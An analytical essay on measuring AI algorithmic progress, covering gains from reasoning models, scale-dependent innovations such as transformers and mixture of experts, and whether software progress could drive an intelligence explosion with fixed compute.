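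Anson Ho and Arden Berg made a similar estimate for the first reasoning models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models. From this, they estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute to match the GPQA Diamond score of o1, the reasoning model probably built on it. Other pairs of models and two mathematics benchmarks gave gains from 1-fold to 100-fold, with a central estimate of about 10-fold.

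About half of this gain, on a log scale, seems to come from training and half from thinking for longer, based on a comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking. If the total gain is tenfold, each half is worth about 3.2-fold. Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20. An ordinary model with 3.2 times the training compute would also cost about 1.8 times as much to run, so the half that comes from training is much closer to software progress in the usual sense.

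Ho and Berg had to guess which models belonged together, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have had improvements besides reasoning. The gain also varied by benchmark. Reasoning made essentially no difference on about a tenth of those they checked, and little difference on one for creative writing. It helped most in mathematics and other areas where a computer can check the answer.

### From a single gain to a yearly rate

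The annual rate implied by a tenfold gain from one innovation depends on how often developers find innovations that good. If they found one every year, post-training would improve efficiency tenfold a year. If they found one every three years, the rate would be about 2.2-fold a year. Anthropic's informal estimate of threefold a year lies between the two.

Post-training compute has been growing from a small base, but developers publish too little about it for analysts to measure the trend. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites an estimate that DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on reinforcement learning for R1, when leading companies often spent tens of millions on pretraining a model. Later in 2025, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than it used for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

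Suppose a developer keeps pretraining compute at 1e25 FLOP and raises reinforcement learning compute from 1e23 to 5e24. Post-training compute grows 50-fold, but total compute grows only 1.5-fold. An analyst who records only pretraining compute will credit the whole improvement to software. An analyst who counts all the compute will still find a large software gain, because the developer added compute to a stage that had used little of it. That gain is real, but it can't recur at the same pace. Another 50-fold increase in post-training would bring total compute to about 2.6e26 FLOP, 17 times as much as before.

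The capabilities of the best models rose faster after reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points for non-reasoning models. But this comparison doesn't separate gains from software from gains from compute, and developers now put less effort into non-reasoning models, so it probably exaggerates what post-training has added.

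### Amodei's fourfold estimate

In 2025, Dario Amodei guessed that efficiency gains were about fourfold a year. He based this on Hernandez and Brown's rate of 1.68-fold for image classifiers, but wrote that progress had probably sped up a lot since then and that the older figure left out hardware and gains from running models more efficiently on it.

That last remark makes the estimate hard to use. Amodei describes a twofold gain as reaching the same score on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million, so he is counting dollars rather than FLOP. If his fourfold gain includes the usual 1.3-fold a year from cheaper hardware, software accounts for about 3.1-fold.

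Byrnes objects in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that some of the remainder may be double counting. Suppose a company uses 60 per cent of its chips' theoretical speed. It doubles the number of chips, and utilisation drops to 40 per cent because the chips spend more time waiting for one another. Its engineers then rewrite the code to bring utilisation back to 60 per cent, and they may well record a 1.5-fold software gain. But the company now performs twice as many FLOP as at the start, so effective compute has only doubled. Multiplying the twofold growth in chips by the 1.5-fold gain would wrongly give a threefold increase.

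His other example is number formats. New chips can do arithmetic faster with less precise numbers, but engineers have to adapt the training method to use them. If this produces a 1.3-fold saving, the engineers may attribute it to better software when an outside analyst has already attributed it to better chips. The gains in both examples are also limited, since utilisation can't exceed 100 per cent and a number can't take up less than one bit.

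Byrnes also makes a weaker objection, that fourfold a year is implausible because it would compound to a 16,000-fold gain over the seven years Amodei had worked on transformers. Amodei said fourfold was the rate "today" and that progress had sped up. If the rate rose smoothly from 1.68-fold in 2020 to 4-fold in 2025, the five-year total would be about 120-fold, compared with about 1,000-fold at a constant 4. Byrnes considers this reading too generous, though he also says he is no expert and wrote the post quickly. He shows how double counting could happen, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how much of the fourfold gain it explains.

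### Which gains can a modeller multiply?

| Gains | Can a modeller multiply them? |
|---|---|
| Growth in training compute and better pretraining software | Yes, if compute means FLOP performed and the software gain leaves out utilisation and chip speed |
| Better pretraining and better post-training | Yes, if the pretraining estimate contains no post-training gains |
| Cheaper hardware and falling prices per answer | No, because the prices already reflect the hardware |
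| Training efficiency and inference efficiency | No, because they overlap |
| Gains from longer reasoning and the number of AI workers | Only after dividing the number of workers by the extra compute per task |

A modeller can multiply the threefold estimate from text prediction by a post-training rate such as Anthropic's, because that estimate is based on loss. The sixfold estimate from benchmarks already includes some post-training, so multiplying it by Anthropic's threefold rate to get 18-fold would count part of the gain twice.

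Multiplying threefold training progress by threefold inference progress to get ninefold is also a mistake. A saving in training compute that shrinks the model also reduces the compute needed to run it, so about 1.7-fold of the inference gain may be the same improvement counted again. If the company instead uses the whole threefold saving to train a more capable model, that model will be about as large as the old one, and the same chips will run about as many copies as before. A takeoff model therefore needs to track the capability of the best system and the compute it uses per task separately.

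## Do a few innovations that work better at large scale account for most of the gain?

A single yearly rate of efficiency gain doesn't account for improvements that save a larger fraction of compute in larger training runs. If a developer adopts one of these and keeps buying chips for larger runs, the fraction saved grows every year even if the developer invents nothing else. In past records, this growth is hard to distinguish from the effect of a steady stream of new ideas.

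*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, compares transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, a type of recurrent network). It concludes that two changes produced most of the gain in pretraining efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and that both help far more at large scale.

### Why a steeper curve gives a growing gain

Reducible loss is the part of the loss above the floor E in the Chinchilla law. Suppose that after C FLOP of training the reducible loss is k₁C^(−a₁) with an old method and k₂C^(−a₂) with a new one. The compute C′ that the old method needs to match the new one satisfies:

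k₁C′^(−a₁) = k₂C^(−a₂)

Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = (k₁/k₂)^(1/a₁) × C^(a₂/a₁ − 1)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If a₂ is larger than a₁, the gain grows with compute.

Gundlach's team found a coefficient k₁ = 39.7 and an exponent a₁ = 0.067 for LSTMs, and k₂ = 86.2 and a₂ = 0.093 for a modern transformer. The ratio of the exponents is 1.39, so the transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM grows with compute C as C^0.39, or about 2.4 times for every tenfold increase in compute. The curves cross near 1e13 FLOP, below which an LSTM would be the better choice.

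| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Compute an LSTM needs to match it (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1e15 | 6e15 | 6× |
| 1e17 | 4e18 | 37× |
| 1e18 | 9e19 | 91× |
| 1.3e22 | 4.7e25 | 3,600× |

The last row uses the paper's figure for typical training compute in 2023. The published gain at that scale is 3,360-fold, which differs slightly from the value in the table because the coefficients are rounded.

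### Replacing one component at a time

Before comparing slopes, the researchers checked whether many small innovations could add up to the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | What the component does | Gain |
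|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of SGD | Decides how to adjust the parameters | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | Tells the model the order of the tokens | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Transforms the signal within each layer | 1.17× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Set how large the adjustments are over time | Less than 1.05× |

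These gains overlap. The researchers also built a "retro" transformer with four old components at once, close to the original 2017 design. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the fitted curves showed only 1.33 times. The researchers compare this to a Model T engine, which would run worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. The size of the overlap is uncertain, because in individual training runs the modern version was 2.7 times as efficient, much closer to the prediction.

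Everything they tested, including the switch from LSTMs, gave a combined gain of 7.9-fold at this small scale. They then multiplied this by estimates from other studies for three things they hadn't tested: about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, 3-fold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The result is about 76-fold, 290 times smaller than 22,000.

### Training old and new designs at several sizes

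The researchers next trained LSTMs, retro transformers and modern transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. They used the same web text and tokens for every model, and searched for good learning rates separately for each design. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, which are data-centre chips from 2017.

The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern one's 0.093, while the LSTM's was 0.067. Six years of refinements to the transformer therefore shifted its curve a little but barely changed its slope. Changing the optimiser from AdamW to SGD also barely changed the slope. A two-layer LSTM did worse than a single-layer one, so using a single-layer baseline doesn't explain the gap between the LSTM and the transformers.

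The single gain of about 7 that Ho and colleagues estimated for the transformer is close to the measured gain at 1e15 FLOP.

### Rebalancing parameters and data

The second large change was a new rule for spending a training budget. In 2020, Kaplan's team had recommended putting most extra compute into larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens as C^0.27. The Chinchilla law of 2022 implied that both should grow at nearly the same rate. At 1.3e22 FLOP, the constants in Gundlach's paper give these recommendations:

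| Rule | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 50 billion | 43 billion |
| Chinchilla | 6 billion | 370 billion |

Nobody trained models to measure this gain. The researchers assumed that the Chinchilla law is correct and used it to predict the loss under each rule:

L = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

They then calculated how much compute the Chinchilla rule would need to reach the loss that the Kaplan rule gives. The two rules are about equally good near 1e19 FLOP, but the Kaplan rule leaves larger models increasingly short of data, so the Chinchilla rule's gain grows to 3.7-fold at 1.3e22 FLOP. The same formula gives about 18-fold at 1e24 and 46-fold at 1e25. These figures assume that developers would have followed the Kaplan rule exactly at every scale. A company that noticed its models were short of data and corrected this would have wasted less compute.

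### What the total means as a yearly rate

A 2026 revision of the paper divides the total gain at 1.3e22 FLOP as follows:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the Kaplan rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other tested innovations | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The first version gave a much larger total of 21,400-fold, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), which contrasts it with a gain of only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 1e18 FLOP. The first version extended the curves to about 1e23 FLOP, the 2024–2025 level on its trend line. By the formula above, that higher compute level accounts for a factor of about 2.2 between the two versions' totals. The remaining factor of about three presumably comes from new fits and a different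 list of innovations.

The yearly rates also differ because people divide the totals over different periods.

| Total gain | Compute (FLOP) | Period | Gain a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,360×, revised version | 1.3e22 | 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 11 months |
| 21,400×, first version | About 1e23 | About 12 years | 2.23× | 10 months |
| 21,400×, Forethought's dates | About 1e23 | 2017–2025 | 3.5× | 7 months |
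| 155×, Forethought's dates | 1e18 | 2017–2025 | 1.9× | 13 months |

Forethought calculates the yearly rate from 2017, when the transformer appeared. The paper calculates it from 2012 because its LSTM is a generic design already available then. However, the LSTM's training settings come mostly from a 2017 study, so the baseline already includes some progress made after 2012. Neither starting date is clearly right, and the choice changes the rate by more than half. A smooth yearly rate describes the gain poorly from either date, because one design change in 2017 produced most of it. Forethought makes the same point about the 155-fold figure, which would shrink to very little without the switch from LSTMs.

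Gundlach's team finds that the measured rate of progress depends on the reference algorithm. If compute grows fourfold a year, a transformer's gain over an LSTM grows by a factor of 4^0.39, or 1.7, a year even if nobody changes the transformer. For a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with historical amounts of compute, the team measures progress of 63 per cent a year against an LSTM. Against ordinary transformers, the same series has a constant twofold gain, so its measured rate of progress is zero. A high rate measured against an LSTM therefore doesn't mean that developers are still finding better algorithms.

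It also means that developers with little compute have gained much less. For models trained with 1e16 FLOP, the researchers estimate that better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by only about 20-fold over the period. By comparison, Moore's law would give a 32-fold gain in ten years.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

Anson Ho writes in an essay for Epoch AI that these results considerably support scale dependence, but he calls the extrapolation heroic. The LSTM runs used less than 1e17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the scale at which the researchers calculate the total gain.

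For the LSTM, the extrapolation is even longer. To match the loss of a transformer trained with 1.3e22 FLOP, an LSTM would need more than 4e25 FLOP, nearly nine orders of magnitude more than the largest LSTM run used. The largest gain the researchers could measure by direct comparison in their experiments is only about 14-fold.

They tested how much the total gain depends on the difference between the two exponents, which is 0.026. Raising or lowering that difference by a quarter, while keeping the measured loss at 1e16 FLOP, gives a total between 485-fold and 35,860-fold, or between 1.8-fold and 2.6-fold per year over eleven years. If they instead keep the coefficients k₁ and k₂ fixed, the total ranges from 17-fold to more than 2 million-fold, but this also changes the predicted losses at scales where they have measurements, so the narrower range is a better guide. Changing the assumed irreducible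 loss affects the total much less.

An error of a quarter is quite possible. The curves fit the data very closely, but that doesn't show that each design was performing at its best. Researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and have published little on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might give the LSTM a steeper curve. Each training update to the LSTM also reached back only 32 tokens, while the transformer could use 128, which may have worsened the LSTM's results.

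One outside check suggests that the extrapolated gain may be somewhat high. At the compute used for the first transformers, Forethought reports a gain of about 91-fold from the paper's curves. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimates 20-fold to 50-fold from the original 2017 translation results. In those results, a transformer trained with 3.3e18 FLOP did at least as well as a rival trained with 7.7e19, and a larger transformer trained with 2.3e19 matched a group of models that took 1.2e21. The check is rough, because the rivals weren't all LSTMs and the task was translation, but it uses models that people actually trained. It supports a large gain from the transformer at compute well above that of the new experiments.

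The gap between the paper's 3,360-fold gain and the older 22,000-fold estimate is larger than the paper suggests. The paper puts it at 6.5-fold and suggests that better data or tokens might fill it. But the 3,360-fold gain covers 2012 to 2023, while Ho's team calculated 22,000-fold for 2014 to 2023. If efficiency doubled every eight months, it would rise about 93,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, making the gap about 28-fold. The experiment with yearly datasets and recipes found a 12-fold gain from better data between 2019 and 2025, which could fill much of this gap but probably not all of it.

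Even if the true total gain were 93,000-fold, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule would account for about 63 per cent of it on a log scale. The claim that these two changes produced most of the progress in pretraining is therefore more reliable than any particular estimate of the total. But the claim applies to a period that ended in 2023 and included the switch to the transformer. Data mattered more in the yearly-recipe experiment, which starts after the transformer appeared.

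### Mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. This lets developers add parameters without a matching increase in compute. Gundlach's team estimated from earlier comparisons that this design improves efficiency at most twofold, and assumed the gain was the same at every scale.

Later evidence suggests that this is too low. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They found that the gain from a mixture-of-experts model over a "dense" model, which uses every parameter for every token, rises as a power of training compute. The gain also rises as the model uses a smaller share of its experts for each token. They predicted a gain of more than sevenfold at 1e22 FLOP for a model that uses 3.1 per cent of its experts.

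They then tested the prediction with a model that has 17.5 billion parameters and uses 0.85 billion for each token. It was trained on the same trillion tokens as a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, using about a seventh of the compute, and it reached a lower loss and scored slightly higher on a set of benchmarks. This is good evidence for the size of the gain, but a single pair of models can't show a trend, so the evidence that the gain grows with compute comes from the smaller runs.

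Forethought cites another study that put the gain at 20-fold at only 1e20 FLOP. Both studies found that the gain grows with compute, but they disagree so much about its size that neither result can safely be extrapolated to frontier training runs. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) adds a theoretical reason for caution. It identifies conditions in which adding experts mainly changes the constant in a scaling law rather than its exponent, so the gain would stay the same as compute grew.

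If the gain does grow, Gundlach's twofold figure understates both recent progress and how much of that progress depends on scale. That growth would explain little of the gap before 2023, because the most efficient of these designs came later.

### Innovations that fail in small models

Sanderson's team proposed a similar distinction six months before Gundlach's paper. They call an innovation compute-independent if it gives similar gains at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps a lot at high compute but does little or harms performance at low compute. They estimated most gains from published results, then tested five innovations by training small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

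| Innovation | Class | Gain from published results | Measured gain, 50 million | Measured gain, 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20× to 50× | – | – |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7× to 11× | – | – |
| Sparse attention (each token looks at only some earlier ones) | Dependent | 4.8× to 7× | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention (uses less memory when running) | Dependent | 1× | 0.67× | 0.93× |
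| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.7× | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67× | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| FlashAttention (the same arithmetic in less time) | Independent | 1× | 1.06× | 1.00× |

The experiments give only weak support for the classification. They cover two model sizes, one about twice the other, and each run stopped after 50,000 steps, whereas full training takes about 600,000. Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together gave a 3.5-fold gain in the smaller model but only 1.8-fold in the larger one, although the classification treats their gains as independent of scale.

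The measured gains for the compute-dependent innovations also don't match the reported losses. In the larger model, both kinds of attention reached a lower loss than the baseline (3.418 and 3.535, against 3.542), so by the team's method both gains should be at least 1. If the losses are right, sparse attention was already helping at 110 million parameters, which would support the classification better than the published gains do.

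In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, Josephson (2025), a member of the team, guessed that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99 per cent of the historical gain, but he doesn't show how he reached that figure. Multiplying the estimates in the table puts their share at between 86 and 89 per cent on a log scale, close to Gundlach's 88 per cent. These two results agree partly because the transformer is the largest item in both lists.

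Josephson's main recent example is DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model. Its final training run took 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on the more powerful H100 for Llama 3.1-405B, which performs no better. This 11-fold ratio is the upper estimate for mixture of experts in the table, but Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in other ways. DeepSeek also used a more compact form of attention and lower-precision arithmetic, and the two companies trained on different data. The comparison shows that a developer with fewer chips can come close to the frontier, but because it involves only one scale, it can't show that the same innovations would have saved less in a small model.

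Tom Davidson objected that researchers might find compute-dependent innovations by extrapolating from small experiments. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most independent researchers can afford. Gundlach's results support Davidson's objection for the transformer, because its steeper slope was visible in models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Other innovations may not show their advantage in such small models. In Anson Ho's essay, one of the people who pretrained OpenAI's GPT-4.5 says that many ideas have the opposite problem, working well in small models but disappointing in large ones.

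### Does post-training depend on scale too?

None of these experiments covers post-training. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers probably depends strongly on scale. A model has to solve some problems by chance before training can reward it, and small models plateau at a much lower level than large ones. Ho adds that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on GPT-2. But nobody has measured how the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning changes with pretraining compute. Such an experiment would be hard to design, because the result also depends on the data and every earlier stage of training.

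Scale dependence can't explain all recent progress. In his February 2026 essay, Ho observes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Gains that grow only with compute would have barely increased, so he considers better data a more likely explanation for that year's improvement.

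## Would software keep improving as fast if compute stopped growing?

Every measured rate of software progress for language models comes from years in which developers also made their training runs several times larger each year. A software intelligence explosion would happen with a nearly fixed stock of chips. If growing compute helped produce the measured gains, the rates are too high to apply to an explosion, and estimates of r, the returns to software research, are too high as well.

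Compute could have helped software improve in two ways. Larger training runs increase the gain from innovations that developers already use, if those innovations work better at scale. More compute for experiments helps researchers find new innovations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists training compute and experimental compute as separate bottlenecks, and assessing them requires different evidence. A company could correct for larger training runs with a few extra measurements, but the role of experiments depends on how well researchers can do without them. Tadepalli leaves out both bottlenecks and models only how far AI labour can replace human labour.

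### What larger training runs add

When an innovation's gain grows with compute, the measured rate has two parts:

measured rate = rate at fixed compute + e × m

When training compute rises by 1 per cent, the transformer's measured efficiency gain over an LSTM rises by about 0.39 per cent, so fourfold annual growth in compute adds 0.54 log points a year to the gain. If the usual estimate of threefold annual software progress (1.10 log points) included that much growth from scale, only 0.56 log points would remain, or 1.7-fold a year. With research labour growing 2.4-fold a year, r, the ratio of software growth to research labour growth in log points, would fall from 1.28 to 0.65.

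In his February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho argues that essentially all existing analyses of an intelligence explosion credit researchers with gains that came from buying more chips. Modellers attribute software progress to research effort, either alone or combined with experiment compute. As far as he knows, none of them explicitly counts growth in training compute as a cause.

Ho sees two ways in which automated researchers might get round the problem. They could find innovations with a much steeper scaling curve, which would give large gains with the compute they already have. They could also find many innovations that help equally at every scale. He suspects both are hard, since otherwise people would have found such innovations already, but he concedes that a data centre full of geniuses might succeed where people haven't. He now considers an explosion less likely than he did before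 studying the question, and puts the chance of software improving by five orders of magnitude in a single year at about 15 per cent.

Researchers have not found such innovations so far, but that is weak evidence about what a workforce thousands of times larger would find. Researchers estimate r to answer that question, so the objection matters mainly for how it changes the estimate.

### Davidson's correction

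Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that scale dependence makes an explosion less likely but expects the effect to be small. The size of the effect depends on how companies measure their progress.

Davidson first uses invented numbers to illustrate a measurement with a large bias. Suppose a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense model at 1e20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 1e25. Researchers discover it when the largest runs use 1e22 FLOP, and an analyst measures its benefit once they use 1e25. The analyst records a fourfold gain, most of which came from the extra compute. Davidson compares this with a gain of 1.1 times at fixed compute, but that is his figure for 1e20. If the gain follows a power law between his two points, it would be about 1.8 times at 1e22, the scale when the design was discovered.

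In his main example, a company trains a leading model with 1e25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3e25 FLOP in 2026. The company wants to know how much its methods improved in between.

| Calculation | Compute used with 2026 methods (FLOP) | Compute that 2025 methods need to match it (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural method | 3e25 | 1e26 | 3.3× |
| Davidson's correction | 1e25 | 2.5e25 | 2.5× |

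The natural way to measure efficiency gains uses the new model as the company trained it. In the corrected version, the company trains a smaller model with the new methods and only 2025's compute, then uses the old scaling curve to estimate how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match it. This is closer to the conditions of an intelligence explosion, in which a company that finds a better method has no larger cluster to run it on.

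In log points, the gain falls by about a quarter, from 1.20 to 0.92, and any r calculated from it falls by the same proportion. With research labour growing 2.4-fold a year, r drops from 1.40 to 1.07. The correction is modest, but many estimates of r are close to 1. Lowering the usual estimate of 1.28 by a quarter gives about 0.97, just below the threshold for an explosion.

Davidson's example probably overstates the correction for an ordinary year. In it, the gain rises by a third when compute triples, which implies an e of 0.26. That is two thirds of the value for the change from LSTMs to transformers. In experiments by Gundlach's team, six years of refinements to the transformer gave an e of less than 0.05. With that value, tripling compute would inflate the gain by only about 5 per cent. A year in which researchers found something as important as the transformer would need a much larger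 correction.

### Why frequent comparisons reduce the bias

If a company measures efficiency gains by comparing each model with its previous one, only the growth in compute between those two models can inflate the result. Mixture of experts may keep getting more valuable as training runs get larger, but once both models use it, its growing advantage over dense models no longer adds to the measured gain.

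More frequent comparisons reduce the bias further. Suppose the company in Davidson's example measures its gain every three months and multiplies the four results. Compute grows only 1.3-fold between measurements, and the methods change less. If the methods improve evenly through the year, the product overstates the yearly gain by about 7 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for one annual comparison.

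Davidson guesses that companies probably measure progress every few months, and that the rumoured efficiency gains of tenfold a year come from the natural method in his example.

His reply applies to companies' internal measurements, but most published estimates of r rely on public records. Ho and colleagues got the threefold rate by fitting one equation to models from eleven years, so they did not compare each year's methods with the previous year's. Their estimate could therefore include more growth from scale than a company's own figures would.

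Davidson wants AI companies to publish the data his correction requires. Outsiders would need the scaling curve for a company's older methods and the performance of its newer methods at the older, smaller scale. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with Davidson and his colleague James Tillman, also argues for publishing these data.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI shared how its pretraining perplexity had improved over time and called on others to do the same. That improvement reflects the combined effect of compute and software. To separate them, a company would also have to disclose the compute used for each model and train models with newer methods at an older compute scale.

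### Scale dependence could also raise expectations

In its notes on scale-dependent algorithms, Forethought argues that these algorithms could either raise or lower a forecast of software progress with fixed compute. The case for lowering it is that, without growing compute, efficiency would have doubled every 13 months in the past instead of every 7.

The case for a higher forecast is that past progress becomes a poorer guide to the future. Forethought groups innovations into pools according to how large training runs must be before the innovations help. Researchers gradually explore a pool as more of them can afford runs of that size. Nobody knows how much a pool contains until runs are large enough. If an explosion began with training runs of 1e32 FLOP, there might therefore be many innovations to find that don't work at 1e27.

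Large runs can also make good ideas easier to recognise. Forethought imagines a world where nobody invented the transformer until 2026. Even a badly built version would then beat an LSTM by perhaps 100-fold, instead of 1,000-fold for a well-built one, and researchers could hardly miss its advantage. At a small scale, the same version might have lost to a carefully tuned LSTM.

The higher forecast has much less evidence behind it. Forethought offers analogies, for example that the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain but can do things no other primate's can. Even if greater scale makes many new ideas available, researchers at a fixed scale can explore only those already within reach, and these may run low. A recent jump in compute would help by leaving more ideas unexplored at the start of an intelligence explosion.

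The same reasoning applies to proposals to limit training runs. Forethought cites a proposed international agreement that would cap them at 1e24 FLOP. Its drafters also wanted to restrict research, because the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a developer at the cap could match a model trained with 1e26 FLOP using today's methods in 4.2 years. At the 13-month doubling time, it would take 7.2 years. The cap would then stay effective for longer, with less need for controls on research.

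### Can more researchers replace experiments?

Even a perfectly corrected rate of software progress might not hold if compute stopped growing, because researchers use compute to test their ideas. During an intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers could rise a thousandfold while their compute for experiments stayed the same. The speed of software progress would then depend on how easily extra thought can replace extra experiments.

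Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this. They combined research compute K and labour L into a single research effort F:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ sets how much compute matters, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

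The table shows what happens when labour rises and compute stays fixed, if the two start with equal weight.

| σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330× | Unlimited |
| 1 | 32× | Unlimited |
| 0.893 | 16× | 325× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× |

If σ is above 1, a large enough workforce can make up for scarce compute, and an explosion requires only that r exceed 1. If σ equals 1, r multiplied by labour's share must exceed 1, which is why Ho and Whitfill divided their estimates by three. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and an explosion requires new ideas to become easier to find as software improves. In that case even a fixed human workforce would eventually produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. A large acceleration is still possible under the ceiling, as the row for 0.893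 shows.

The estimate of σ comes from how companies respond to prices. When researchers become more expensive relative to compute, a company that wants to keep costs down uses more compute per researcher. σ is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises for each 1 per cent rise in the relative wage. The data consist of 27 observations, one per company per year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

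With raw compute as the input, the estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes. A second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training run, so it measures a company's useful research input as its research compute divided by its training compute. This is roughly the number of near-frontier experiments the company can run. The estimate of σ then falls to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

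The results differ because the two versions use different prices. A unit of computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies shifted their spending towards compute, as they would if it were a good substitute for labour. But the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages because frontier models grew so quickly. Companies still increased their spending on experiments relative to labour, which suggests that they couldn't easily replace experiments with labour.

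| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, while 2.58 is above it. The estimate from 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be below 1 too. The raw-compute result therefore supports an explosion less strongly than its main estimate suggests.

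The near-frontier result has a more basic problem. Companies rarely disclose their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. With a constant ratio, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data. They warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. If extra researchers were useless without extra experiments, a company running the same number of experiments every year would have had no reason to hire more researchers, yet these companies kept hiring. However, the headcounts also include staff who worked on products or operations, so not all of the new hires were researchers.

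Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the versions. The raw-compute version has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute shouldn't have changed the estimate, and it changed the estimate a lot. The choice depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If they can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth the size of frontier runs, they can do a thousand times as many useful experiments. AI researchers could keep raising the ceiling on research effort if they kept getting better at extrapolating, but a fixed advantage wouldn't remove it. Innovations whose value shows only at large scale would make extrapolation harder.

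*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on a compute bottleneck mixed, which is fair. Companies in the sample could buy more compute whenever wages rose. An explosion would instead lead to vast amounts of labour per chip, and no company has yet operated that way.

### A forecast driven by compute alone

Three months after the study with Wu, Whitfill and colleagues built a forecast on the assumption that experiment compute is the only research input. This assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion because it means neither human nor AI labour affects progress. They call the assumption contestable and say the forecast holds only while compute is the main constraint.

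The research equation then has experiment compute in place of labour. Under steady growth, software improves at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. If training and experiment compute both grow by m log points a year, METR's time horizon grows at this rate:

growth of time horizon = k × (1 + λ/β) × m

Here k is 0.454, their estimate of how strongly the time horizon responds to training compute. With the OpenAI-based estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, a time horizon that doubles every seven months requires compute to grow about 3.8-fold a year. If m halves, so that compute grows about twofold a year, the time horizon doubles every 14 months. In this model, a slowdown in compute slows both the growth of training runs and the improvement of software.

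If compute stopped growing, software would still improve, but more and more slowly. If software starts out improving threefold a year and λ is 0.6, as Davidson and Houlden assume, the yearly rate falls to about 1.9-fold after one year, 1.6-fold after two and 1.3-fold after five. On these assumptions, a threefold rate measured before the halt would be far too high within a year.

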